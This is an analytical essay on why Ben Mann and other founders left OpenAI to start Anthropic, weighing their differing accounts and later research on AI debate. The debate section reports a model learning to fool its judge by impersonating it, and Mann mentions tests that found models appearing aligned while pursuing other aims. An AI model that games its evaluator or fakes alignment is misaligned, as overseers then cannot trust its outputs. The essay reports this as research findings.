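# Ben Mann's account of why he left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic

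## OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, and Ben Mann's part in it

Benjamin Mann is a software engineer who worked on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Around the end of that year, he and a group of colleagues left, and they went on to start Anthropic. The two companies now compete to build the most capable AI models, and both say they exist to make the arrival of very powerful AI go well. Mann explained the move in July 2025 on Lenny's Podcast, a show about the technology business. He said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked of three "tribes" that had to keep one another in check, and that safety did not come first when it counted. The weight his explanation deserves depends partly on what OpenAI was then, what Mann did there and who left with him.

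### A non-profit that needed money

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. In its yearly filings for 2016 and 2017, the laboratory gave its goal as advancing AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (Fortune, 2026). It also wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its work openly.

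When people speak of OpenAI's mission, they usually mean the one in its 2018 charter, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "safe" appears in the next sentence, where OpenAI says it will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others do so.

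Two of the charter's principles matter for what followed. Under "long-term safety", OpenAI commits itself to the research needed to make AGI safe, and worries that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore makes an unusual promise, the merge-and-assist clause: if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Under "technical leadership", the charter holds that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because safety and policy advocacy alone would not be enough. Apart from that late-stage case, it does not rank the two. An employee in 2020 could have cited it in good faith for more safety work or for a bigger model. (The promise to step aside was still in force then. OpenAI's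 newer principles, from April 2026, omit it, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.)

OpenAI had also anticipated in its charter that it would need "substantial resources", and in 2019 it sought them. In March it set up a for-profit arm controlled by the non-profit's board. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times their stake, and anything above that cap would go to the non-profit. Altman, who had worked at OpenAI part-time while also running the startup incubator Y Combinator, became chief executive. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion.

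GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and it could attempt many tasks from a written instruction and a few examples, with no extra training for each task. Soon afterwards OpenAI opened an API, an interface that let other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. In its year-end announcement, OpenAI (2020) called the API its first commercial product. OpenAI had once described itself as free of any need for financial return, but in little more than a year it had acquired investors, a very large corporate partner and a commercial product.

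### Mann's work, and the trouble with his dates

Mann traces his interest in AI safety to science fiction and then to *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the interview, transcribed in full as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he recalls reading the book "in around 2016". He came away from it thinking how hard it would be to get an AI system trained with the methods of the day to understand human values at all. He "immediately decided" that he had to join OpenAI, and he did. He had heard of it only because a friend knew Brockman, then its chief technology officer.

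Mann describes his work at OpenAI as partly research and partly product. He says he was "one of the first authors" of the GPT-3 paper, which lists him second of 31 authors, after Tom Brown, and credits the first four with equal contributions. According to the paper's contributions statement, Mann worked on the training infrastructure and, with Alec Radford, collected and filtered the training text. He also gave demonstrations for Microsoft "to help raise a billion dollars from them", and handled transferring GPT-3 to Microsoft's systems so that its cloud service, Azure, could run the model.

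Microsoft announced its billion-dollar investment in July 2019, ten months before GPT-3 appeared. If Mann's demonstrations helped to win that investment, at least some of them must have shown something earlier, most likely GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced that February. Mann does not say that he demonstrated GPT-3, but he mentions the paper, the demonstrations and the transfer one after another, so a listener naturally connects them. Speaking five years later, he may also be combining demonstrations from before and after the deal.

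His starting date is less certain. Mann gives none, and his description of the early laboratory does not quite fit the rest of his account. He says "Elon was there and Sam wasn't really there," which, read literally, means he arrived before Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. There is only weak evidence of a later start. The Org's *Benjamin Mann*, an undated career profile, lists jobs between his 2011 degree and OpenAI at Google and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Buteau's *Lessons from Ben Mann* mentions a 2019 experiment in which Mann and collaborators trained Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, on 128 graphics processors, but does not say who employed him.

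Mann mentions Musk only a few sentences after mentioning 2016 in the same answer, so he may be describing OpenAI as it was when he first heard of it and decided to join. That would also fit Altman's absence, since Altman was still running Y Combinator in 2016. It would not establish when Mann arrived. The GPT-3 paper places him at OpenAI by early 2020, and the Microsoft demonstrations, if they preceded the deal, place him there by the first half of 2019.

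This uncertainty matters only a little, because the events Mann gives as reasons for leaving happened while Altman ran the company day to day, and Mann was there for most or all of that time.

### Who left, and when

Dario Amodei's departure was the first to become public. He was vice president of research and, according to his own website, led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Staff heard the news at a meeting in December 2020, and OpenAI announced it on 29 December, adding that "a handful" of colleagues were joining him in a new project. Jack Clark and Chris Olah said on Twitter at about the same time that they were leaving too. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, also left in December.

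Anthropic was founded in January 2021. Other OpenAI staff joined over the next weeks, including Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February. In May 2021 the company announced its first funding round, $124 million led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

The table lists the leavers' jobs at OpenAI and their jobs at Anthropic as of October 2026. The source for Mann's Anthropic job is Dina (2026), *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, and the source for the others is Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*.

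| Leaver | Job at OpenAI | Job at Anthropic, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | Chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | President and board chair |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Head of the Anthropic Institute |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research (how models work inside) | Head of interpretability research |
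| Tom Brown | Engineer, first-named author of the GPT-3 paper | Chief compute officer |
| Sam McCandlish | Researcher on how models improve with scale | Chief architect |
| Jared Kaplan | Research consultant, also a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University | Chief science officer |
| Ben Mann | Member of technical staff | Co-lead of Anthropic Labs |

Several of these people had built GPT-3, so it is hard to describe the group simply as OpenAI's safety staff. In the interview, Mann called them "basically the leads of all safety teams". The podcast's page, Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, goes further and describes him leaving "with the entire safety team". Even Mann's wording is a little too broad. Paul Christiano, who led work on aligning language models, announced his departure in late January 2021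 and then founded a separate organisation, the Alignment Research Center. Jan Leike arrived at about the same time to lead OpenAI's alignment work.

Sources disagree about the year Mann left. The podcast's host said the group left at the end of 2020, and Mann did not correct this. Dina says he left in 2021. The dates may be only weeks apart, and both could be defensible if he gave notice in December and finished in January.

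### Seven founders or eight

Mann is usually described in public as a co-founder of Anthropic. The company had to file a prospectus before selling shares to the public. That document, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, names Dario and Daniela Amodei and refers to "our five other co-founders", which makes seven. Those seven are the initial members of the Founder LLC, a company that is to hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

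That is a great deal of power, but it does not extend to the whole board. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board's directors.

According to a footnote quoted by Dina, Mann is "often referred to as a co-founder" and has been part of Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, but he is not a member of the Founder LLC and will have no say in how its share votes. The prospectus's other references to co-founders exclude him. By Lichtenberg's tally, each of the seven owns roughly 240 million shares, or about 1.4% of the company. The ownership table does not list Mann, so the size of his stake is not public.

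Zara Stone of the San Francisco Standard, whose report Dina relays, asked Anthropic about the omission. A spokesperson replied that Mann's role had not changed and that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". Less than two weeks before the filing, Anthropic called him "cofounder Ben Mann" when it opened an office in Singapore. But Dario Amodei spoke of seven co-founders at a Bloomberg event in 2024, and a company video that December, billed as a conversation among the co-founders, featured seven people. The count of seven is therefore at least two years older than the prospectus, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic demoted Mann for the share sale. Neither the footnote nor the spokesperson's reply explains why he isn't counted among the seven.

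The footnote confirms that Mann was at Anthropic from the start, so he took part in the departure rather than hearing about it as a later recruit. It doesn't settle how much he knew about the decision to leave, because it allocates votes in 2026, and someone without a vote now could still have been involved in December 2020.

Mann was an engineer and researcher on OpenAI's most important project, so he was well placed to hear what Altman told the staff and why his colleagues said they were leaving. But he was less senior than the Amodeis, who were vice presidents. If the break also involved arguments among executives or with the board, he may have known of them only secondhand, and in the interview he doesn't claim to have taken part in any. He mostly says "we felt", and doesn't say who first proposed leaving or when he agreed to go.

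## Mann's explanation: three tribes, and safety not coming first

In July 2025 Lenny Rachitsky, the podcast's host, asked Mann what he had seen at OpenAI that made the group feel it had to start its own company. Going by the chapter times on Lenny's Newsletter, the subject takes up about three minutes of a 75-minute episode. Mann answers in the loose order of speech, but the transcript, *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann*, contains an argument that runs roughly like this:

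1. Altman told staff that OpenAI had a safety tribe, a research tribe and a startup tribe, which needed to keep one another in check.
2. Mann thought this was the wrong approach, because making AGI safe was the mission of the whole company.
3. When push came to shove, he and his colleagues felt, safety was not the top priority.
4. Safety work matters most "on the margin", meaning that each extra person counts for a lot, because so few people do it.
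5. The group therefore wanted an organisation that worked at the frontier and put safety ahead of everything else.

Mann mentions the tribes only as "one weird thing about OpenAI", and he presents them as a symptom of safety not coming first. He says "that was fundamentally why we left" directly after remarking on how few people work on safety. He may have meant his whole answer, since he ends by saying that it comes down to whether safety is the number one priority.

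### Three tribes in balance

Mann says "whenever I heard that", so Altman presumably used the image more than once. Mann does not say when Altman used it, or what a tribe could do if it disagreed with the other two.

There is a good case for such a balance. A company with investors and a product is under pressure to release things whether or not anyone admits it. A chief executive who names safety as one of three groups acknowledges that its interests differ from those of researchers who want bigger models and staff who want customers. This gives safety staff standing to object. Banks separate risk officers from traders for much the same reason. Safety staff can also be wrong. If nobody could challenge them, they might delay a model for little benefit, and OpenAI might lose the technical lead that its charter treats as necessary.

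One objection to this arrangement is that having the other tribes keep safety in check assumes OpenAI could have too much of it. The research and startup tribes would also often want the same thing, a larger model released sooner, which would leave safety outnumbered two to one. Altman would presumably have settled disputes himself, so safety's influence would have depended on him. And staff in the other two tribes could easily conclude that safety was somebody else's job.

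It matters a lot whether the safety tribe could stop a release on its own or could only argue against it, and Mann doesn't say. But he thinks safety should come first, and a balance among three equal tribes rules that out even when it works well. Altman's description alone therefore gave someone with Mann's standard reason to worry.

Mann's appeal to the mission is weaker than it sounds, because all three tribes could find support in OpenAI's charter. The best reply on Mann's behalf is that research and money are in the charter as means to safe and beneficial AGI, so it is odd to weigh that goal against them as if they were rival interests. He can't be objecting to having a separate safety group, because Anthropic has one too.

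### No decision named

Mann's central claim is that "when push came to shove, we felt like safety wasn't the top priority". He gives no example of a model, release, contract or budget where safety came second. Rachitsky did not ask for one and next asked how Anthropic avoids falling behind. The Microsoft partnership and the sale of access to GPT-3 are possible examples, but Mann mentions his own work for Microsoft in the same answer without complaint.

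Later in the interview, Mann defends Anthropic against the charge that it talks up danger for publicity, and he gives a specific example. The company built a prototype consumer product that let its model operate a person's computer, could not make it safe enough, and released the capability only to software developers. He offers nothing comparable about OpenAI. He may have been discreet or short of time, or he may have had in mind a general atmosphere rather than a single event. Without such detail, this part of the account is good evidence of what Mann believed, weaker evidence of what his colleagues believed, and little evidence of what OpenAI's managers did.

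The claim is also modest, because safety could have ranked second at OpenAI and still have had staff and money and won a fair number of internal disputes.

Mann then concedes that there are "good reasons" for seeing things differently. Someone who expected safety to be easy to solve, thought it would not have much impact, or saw almost no chance of a very bad outcome might well act as OpenAI did. In his account, the two sides disagreed about the size and difficulty of the problem, and he doesn't accuse Altman or anyone else of bad faith.

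Mann's list also leaves out the possibility that someone agreed with him entirely about the danger and still favoured OpenAI's course, believing that only a rich company with the best models would have any say in how AI turned out. Mann makes the same argument for Anthropic. He says he now works on products instead of AI research because without an "economic engine" Anthropic would lack the revenue to pay for safety research and the influence to shape policy. He also recalls starting its product team and persuading the whole company that it needed a product, so in effect he built Anthropic's startup tribe. His disagreement with OpenAI must therefore be about which side won when safety and business conflicted, but he gives no example of this.

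### Few people, large stakes

Mann's figures for the marginal argument date from July 2025, when he put the industry's capital spending at about $300 billion a year and the number of people working on safety worldwide at "maybe less than a thousand". That comes to at least $300 million a year for every safety worker.

The comparison is uneven because it sets chips and data centres against people. It would be fairer to compare spending on each. If a safety worker cost $1 million a year, a generous assumption, a thousand of them would cost $1 billion, still only a third of 1% of the total.

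The figures also describe 2025, but the group left in 2020. Mann says elsewhere in the interview that spending roughly doubles every year, which would put it at a little over $9 billion when they left. Unless the number of safety workers also grew about 32-fold over those five years, the ratio of spending to safety workers was less extreme in 2020. There were presumably fewer safety workers then too, though, and his argument depends mainly on how few there were.

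Mann calls a good outcome from AI overwhelmingly likely and puts the chance of an extremely bad one between 0 and 10%. To explain why that is enough to worry about, he asks the listener to imagine a 1% chance of dying on their next flight. Most people would think twice about boarding, and with AI the whole future of humanity is at stake.

The value of one more safety worker is the amount by which that person lowers the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose the probability is 1%, eight billion lives are at stake, and one extra worker removes a thousandth of the danger. The probability falls from 1% to 0.999%, which saves 80,000 lives on average. This estimate depends almost entirely on the thousandth, which is an invented figure. If the true figure is zero, the extra worker saves no lives, however few people work on the problem. A neglected field may have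 plenty of useful work left to do, or nobody may know what to do in it.

Mann addresses this outside the passage about leaving. He describes Anthropic's three possibilities: alignment is practically impossible, it happens more or less by default, or its difficulty lies in between and the outcome depends on the work people do. He thinks the evidence favours the middle case, partly because Anthropic's techniques seem to be working and partly because its laboratory tests have found models that appear aligned while pursuing some other aim. In the middle case, an extra researcher could matter a great deal. But his view of the evidence dates from 2025 and is based on models that did not exist when he left OpenAI.

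### Whether a new company adds anything

The group's move did not itself increase the number of people working on safety, so even if extra safety workers are valuable, that alone does not justify leaving one company to found another. The number could rise later if OpenAI filled the empty posts, or if Anthropic hired people who would not otherwise have worked on safety. The people who left might also have got more done at a company where nobody had to keep them in check. Mann's answer relies mostly on this last possibility, which is plausible, though he does not state it explicitly.

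Despite these gains, founding Anthropic also added one more competitor. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. Joe Benton shares Mann's worry but responded differently, leaving a frontier company for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Dario Amodei has acknowledged some of the same pressure, admitting that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. None of this shows that the founding group chose wrongly in 2020, but putting safety first takes more than founding a company with that intention, since the new company faces much the same commercial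 pressure as the old one.

The flight comparison does little to explain the group's decision. A passenger facing a 1% risk has good reason to stay at home, but the group founded another AI company, believing it would build more carefully.

Mann gives a reason for being at the frontier when he discusses Anthropic's experiments on its own models. He says a company with the best models can provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory and learn about the risks before they appear in public. He is less clear about when this became part of the plan. He says the group wanted from the outset to be "on the frontier", but then describes combining safety with the frontier as a question "we've sort of tacked on since then". He also says they first expected it to be one or the other, so they probably wanted both at the start and only later came to believe they could have both.

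### The debate experiments

Mann admits that the group did not know whether safety research would make any progress. His example is debate, a method for supervising an AI system on questions its supervisor cannot answer unaided. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who knows less than they do (a human, in the simplest version) reads the exchange and picks a winner. The winner earns the reward in training. The hope is that the models learn to tell the truth, because a false claim should be harder to defend than a true one when an equally able opponent is looking for the flaw.

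Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the debate technique in 2018. Mann says that by the time the group left OpenAI, they had tried "a bunch" of it, but the models weren't good enough and they had basically no results. That slightly undersells the early work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the 2018 proposal included image-classification experiments in which the debaters helped a limited judge. Mann's diagnosis holds up well for language models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which debates between skilled humans helped judges but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not, which suggests that the weaker GPT-3 had little chance of succeeding.

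Mann adds that "now that exact technique is working". The evidence published by July 2025 gave him some support. A month earlier, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had reported an experiment in which people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. Debate between two AI systems improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while arguing with a single AI adviser reduced it by 1.3%. But earlier results with AI debaters had been mixed, and were best when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, which suggests that part of the benefit came from debaters giving the judge evidence from the text.

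Research since then has mostly supported Mann's view, with conditions. The closest test of debate with a human judge is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. Judges chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technical developments, before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they still chose wrongly about 42% of the time after the debate. Accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing because the experiment was set up so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. A single adviser produced no improvement. Results for AI judges were inconsistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though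 that drop could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues help explain the inconsistency. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles, with a critic free to agree or disagree with each answer. The critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. In this setting, further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit beyond the critic's first statement.

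Neither experiment trained a model through debate, which is the method's ultimate purpose. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did so in August 2026, training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model's verdicts as its only measure of success. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool this judge, for instance by inserting text that impersonated it, and accuracy fell as rewards rose. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it won almost every time by writing at great length. Researchers can check answers in mathematics, but debate matters most for questions whose answers can't be checked, and the researchers call it an open question whether the benefit carries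 over.

Mann's claim therefore went beyond the published research when he made it. He may have known of unpublished results at Anthropic, but he cites none. The later studies bear out his broader point that an idea that failed with 2020 models could succeed with better ones. This also gives the founding group a safety reason for wanting to be at the frontier, although Mann presents it as something that turned out well, not something they foresaw.

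### Mann's other tellings

The July 2025 interview appears to be the only detailed account of the departure that Mann has given in public. A few weeks earlier, he spoke with Sarah Guo and Elad Gil for 41 minutes on another technology podcast, No Priors, in an episode titled *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?* (2025). The episode's description covers Claude 4, agents that control computers and ways of measuring AI's economic effect, and does not mention OpenAI. The description may omit some of what they discussed, but the departure was evidently not a main subject.

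The material published with the July interview differs from what Mann said in it. The episode opens with a montage of clips that cuts his answer about OpenAI to one sentence, that they felt safety wasn't the top priority. The montage omits the tribes, the qualifiers "I think" and "when push came to shove", and the concession that followed. The short biography in the notes on Lenny's Newsletter leaves out the disagreement and attributes his departure to a mission "to ensure that AI benefits humanity", which is very nearly the mission in OpenAI's own charter.

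## How the other founders of Anthropic explain the departure

Dario Amodei's explanations of the departure have grown harsher with time. In 2022 he described a group of colleagues who wanted to pursue their own research plan, but by 2026 he was talking about dishonesty. His sister Daniela and the other five founders have said much less, and in milder terms.

### A plan of their own

The two Amodeis gave an early joint account in March 2022, on the podcast of a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela says the founders wanted to make "a focused research bet" with a small set of people who agreed about AI research and safety. (She was already counting seven of them, more than four years before the prospectus did.)

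Dario called the bet "scaling plus safety". Scaling means building larger models and training them with more data and computing power. The founders expected it to be a big part of the path to AGI, so they wanted to do their safety research on large models. Dario said that as models grow, their average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly, but particular skills can appear abruptly. For example, a model with five billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion succeeded 70 or 80% of the time. More powerful systems might change just as suddenly, and he wanted to study such jumps beforehand.

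At OpenAI, the group had been making this bet inside a larger organisation. Dario said they came to want an organisation that "could make all its strategic decisions with this bet in mind". Neither he nor Daniela criticised OpenAI when explaining the move, but they left to gain control over strategy, which they presumably lacked there. Dario has since made that complaint more bluntly.

At a Fortune conference in July 2023, Dario Amodei said that the group held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues at OpenAI (*Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*, Fortune, 2023). One was that models would keep improving, almost without end, with more computing power. The other was that scaling was not enough, because computing power does not determine a model's values. He said the group's members trusted one another, so they left to start a company based on these beliefs. Because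 Dario thought most of his colleagues had too little faith in bigger models, his account fits poorly with the idea that the group left simply because OpenAI was moving too fast.

This plan does not fit Mann's recollection that the founders at first expected to have to choose between safety and the frontier. The Amodeis presented combining the two as the founding idea. They spoke about 15 months after the departure, while Mann spoke four and a half years after it.

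The co-founders' video of December 2024, made without Mann, also supports the Amodeis. Sozai's machine-made transcript, *Building Anthropic*, labels Dario as the speaker who says that early models were not smart enough for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He calls this "the whole reason for scaling these models up". This suggests that he linked safety to scale while still at OpenAI, though the phrase is hard to take literally. Mann is probably wrong about the plan, at least as the Amodeis saw it.

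### Microsoft and commercial products

The Financial Times had already reported a different explanation in May 2021, when Anthropic announced its first funding round. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) cited two people familiar with the split, who said it followed "differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft's 2019 investment. The full sentence, which Matuschak quotes in *Anthropic AI*, a page of notes on the company, places the disagreement after the investment but does not say the investment caused it.

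Dario rejects the Microsoft explanation in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, an interview from November 2024: "People say we left because we didn't like the deal with Microsoft. False." He also denies that the group objected to commercial products, pointing out that they had built GPT-3 and that he had helped sell it. He acknowledges that there were many questions about exactly how to do the Microsoft deal. His concern was finding a way to powerful AI that was "cautious, straightforward, honest" and that built trust.

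Dario's answer is closer to the newspaper's report than the word "False" suggests. Arguments over the terms of a partnership, and over how a company should bring its technology into the world, are differences about the company's direction, and the newspaper's two sources may have meant only that. Dario is rejecting the cruder claim that the group opposed the deal or opposed selling things at all.

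That denial is believable, because Mann gave demonstrations for Microsoft and the group stayed for well over a year after the investment. But Dario also had a motive for the denial. By September 2023 Anthropic had itself raised billions from companies including Google and Amazon, as Fortune noted, so a founding story about refusing such money would have been awkward. He does not say which terms of the Microsoft deal the group disputed. Commercial pressure would matter a great deal to the story if the dispute was over who controlled the models, for instance, but very little if it was over technical arrangements.

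### From rival visions to distrust

Dario told Fridman that over his years at OpenAI he had formed a particular vision of how to handle powerful AI and what principles the organisation should have. He said OpenAI was coming to accept scaling and that safety had, in a way, always been part of its messaging, but he wanted safety to be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He would not discuss anyone else's vision, and he called arguing with someone else's vision "incredibly unproductive". He said it was better to leave with people you trust and run "a clean experiment". In his view, if the new company does well, its rivals will copy its good practices, which he calls the "race to the top".

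Dario fills a gap in Mann's argument by explaining how moving safety-minded people to a new company helps elsewhere. He argues that a successful competitor has more influence than a subordinate. Rivals who see a better approach working change their behaviour "in a much more compelling way than if they're your boss".

The argument works best for safety measures that also attract customers or recruits, since rivals have little commercial reason to copy one that only loses money. The experiment also cannot be very clean, because a new competitor changes the conditions under which OpenAI makes decisions.

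Dario has been more direct about OpenAI's leaders in other interviews. In one that The Decoder reported, probably from 2025, he says he left because he had lost trust in their sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. He had led the GPT-3 project, but people at the top made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. In the same interview, he speaks of working for someone who is "not an honest person". In remarks reported by NDTV, he says OpenAI talked a lot about doing AI the right way, but he was not convinced it was seriously committed to it.

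Dario Amodei went furthest in June 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him what had really happened. In the long version of that interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he says there were valid disagreements about safety, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave", and adds that his own employees disagree with him too. He says it is very hard to stay when you feel that people are dishonest, that their values are not what they claim and that they are "not in it for the reasons that they say". He mentions "disturbing patterns of behavior" but describes none, and he names nobody in that answer. A shorter cut, Bloomberg Originals' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, includes the charge of dishonesty but omits the "patterns of behavior" and the comparison with disagreements at Anthropic.

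Dario's account conflicts with Mann's on this point. Mann thought the priority OpenAI gave to safety was reason enough to leave, but Dario would not have left over that kind of disagreement.

The two accounts can be partly reconciled. If OpenAI's leaders promised to put safety first and then put it second, Mann may be describing the ranking and Dario the broken promise. But if Altman had said openly that safety was one priority among several, Mann's reasoning implies that the group should still have left, while Dario's implies that it might have stayed. If Mann's story about the tribes is right, Altman did tell staff something like that, which counts a little against the charge that he hid his priorities, at least from his employees. He could still have given outsiders a different impression, or said one thing to staff and done another.

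Dario's public statements alone can't establish whether he felt this distrust in 2020 or came to it later. He had reasons to be tactful in 2022, when he ran a young company in a small field and still had former colleagues at OpenAI. By 2026 he was running its strongest competitor, and he told Chang that the market and public opinion would decide between the two, so he had something to gain from a harsher story. His remarks to Fridman about honesty and recruiting show that he felt some distrust by 2024. But they came a year after OpenAI's board had briefly dismissed Altman, and Dario voiced no such distrust when he explained the departure in 2022 and 2023.

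### Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and the 2024 video

Daniela has mostly kept to the explanation she gave in 2022. In the autumn of 2024 she told Lightspeed, a venture capital firm, that the founders had "a strong vision" for developing the technology. She was a little franker in the December video, where she said it felt as though the founders "couldn't keep doing what we were doing" at OpenAI and had to do it by themselves. She did not say what they could no longer do there. She spoke warmly of the people at OpenAI. She had joined because it was a non-profit with a lofty mission and good people, and because it seemed "a little bit of a mess" and she could help to run it better.

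In the video, another founder recalls Daniela asking, after they had finished GPT-3, whether they had heard of "something called trust and safety". This is the technology industry's usual name for preventing abuse of a product, and she had run such teams at the payments company Stripe. If the idea was new to the people who had built GPT-3, OpenAI was at an early stage in this work just as it began to sell access to the model. The story hardly proves that Altman neglected safety, because the founders tell it as a joke and Daniela was herself OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy.

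Kaplan gives a practical reason and doesn't criticise OpenAI. He had become convinced that AI's impact was rising very steeply and that the work needed a lot of capital. He could have stayed in physics, but he wanted to build an institution with people he trusted "to try to make AI go well". He says he would never recommend founding a company and regards it as a means to an end.

It is harder to tell what the other four think. heuristi.ca's *Building Anthropic*, a longer transcript of the video, doesn't name the speakers, so they can be identified only from context. Clark is recognisable from his stories about being a journalist. He recalls using GPT-2 to write fake news articles and messaging Dario about the policy implications, after which they worked together on the model's release. He calls that release a "slightly strange, safety-oriented thing" and Anthropic a much larger one. OpenAI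 held back the full GPT-2 for much of 2019 over fears of misuse. This is evidence against a simple version of Mann's complaint, because it shows that safety concerns did sometimes determine OpenAI's decisions, at least before GPT-3.

Brown was raising safety in public about four months before the group left, though he was not explaining a decision to leave. The CEOInterviews.AI profile *Tom Brown* describes an August 2020 talk on GPT-3 in which he said that "the stakes are becoming high" as more resources went into AI, and called for research on making models easier to interpret and more robust. The video contains no remark about leaving that is clearly McCandlish's or Olah's.

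The most revealing speaker in the video is not identified in the transcript. Kaplan and the Amodeis give their reasons separately, so he is almost certainly Clark, Brown, McCandlish or Olah. He had joined OpenAI because it was a non-profit where he could focus on safety. Over time it became a worse fit, and there were "some difficult decisions", but he did not want to leave. He doubted that more AI laboratories would be good for the world, and he relied heavily on Dario's and Daniela's judgement. Once the group had left, he argued for a long time that they should start a non-profit devoted only to safety research. He gave way because of practical constraints, which he does not list, though Kaplan's remark about capital suggests that money was one of them.

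Mann's "we felt" leaves all this out. At least one founder had to be persuaded to leave, even though he accepted that OpenAI had become a poor place for his work. The argument over a non-profit may also explain why Mann remembers a choice between safety and the frontier, since this founder was proposing to give up the frontier.

Another unidentified founder says none of them wanted to start a company but they felt it was their duty. A third explains the timing, which Mann does not. This founder says that in 2020, after GPT-3, they could see where the technology was going and feared passing a "point of no return" if they did not act soon and together.

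### The tribes, and a comparison

None of the other seven mentions tribes in these interviews or attributes a similar remark to Altman. The nearest parallel is a passage in the video describing a "dysfunctional" company, where safety staff insist on one thing, product staff insist on another, and researchers care only about their own work. The person at the top must then decide between them while knowing less than any of them. The founders say that at Anthropic, by contrast, everyone faces the same trade-offs together. Dario made a similar point to Fridman when he said that a company of "fiefdoms" struggles to get anything done.

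The three groups in the video closely match Mann's three tribes, with product in place of startup. Some of the founders may have had OpenAI in mind, but nobody in the video says so, and the problem is common in large companies. The passage shows that the founders share Mann's dislike of such an arrangement, but it does not confirm that Altman described OpenAI that way.

If Mann and Dario are each speaking for the whole group, they contradict each other on two points. They disagree about whether a dispute over safety was enough to make the group leave, and about whether the group planned from the start to combine safety with work at the frontier. The other differences are mostly of emphasis. Daniela and Kaplan talk about what they wanted to build and say little about what was wrong at OpenAI, which is compatible with either man's account. A dash in the table means that no identifiable statement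 discussed here covers the point.

| Founder | Safety's rank at OpenAI | Distrust of its leaders | Commercial pressure | Trusted group, shared plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben Mann | Not the top priority when it counted | Alleges no bad faith | Not given as a reason | Wanted a frontier organisation that put safety first |
| Dario Amodei | Doubted that OpenAI was serious about it | Decisive, by his 2026 account | Denies leaving over Microsoft or commercial products | Yes, since his 2022 account |
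| Daniela Amodei | — | — | — | Yes, her main reason |
| Jared Kaplan | — | — | Mentions only AI's need for capital | Yes |
| Jack Clark | — | — | — | Recalls earlier safety work with the group |
| Tom Brown | — | — | — | — |
| Sam McCandlish | — | — | — | — |
| Chris Olah | — | — | — | — |
| Unidentified (one of the last four) | OpenAI became a worse fit for his safety work | — | — | Trusted the Amodeis, but was reluctant to leave |

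## Where the accounts part, and what the evidence shows

### Rival groups at OpenAI

The journalist Karen Hao's reporting also describes rival groups at OpenAI. She writes of a "Safety clan" there in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*. Intelligibberish (2026), a website that summarises her reporting, lists the factions as Exploratory Research, Safety and Startup, which are almost the same names Mann gives his three tribes. This is weak evidence because the summary is secondhand. The book came out two months before Mann's interview, so Hao can't have taken the names from the interview. Mann may have read the book, though he says he heard the names from Altman.

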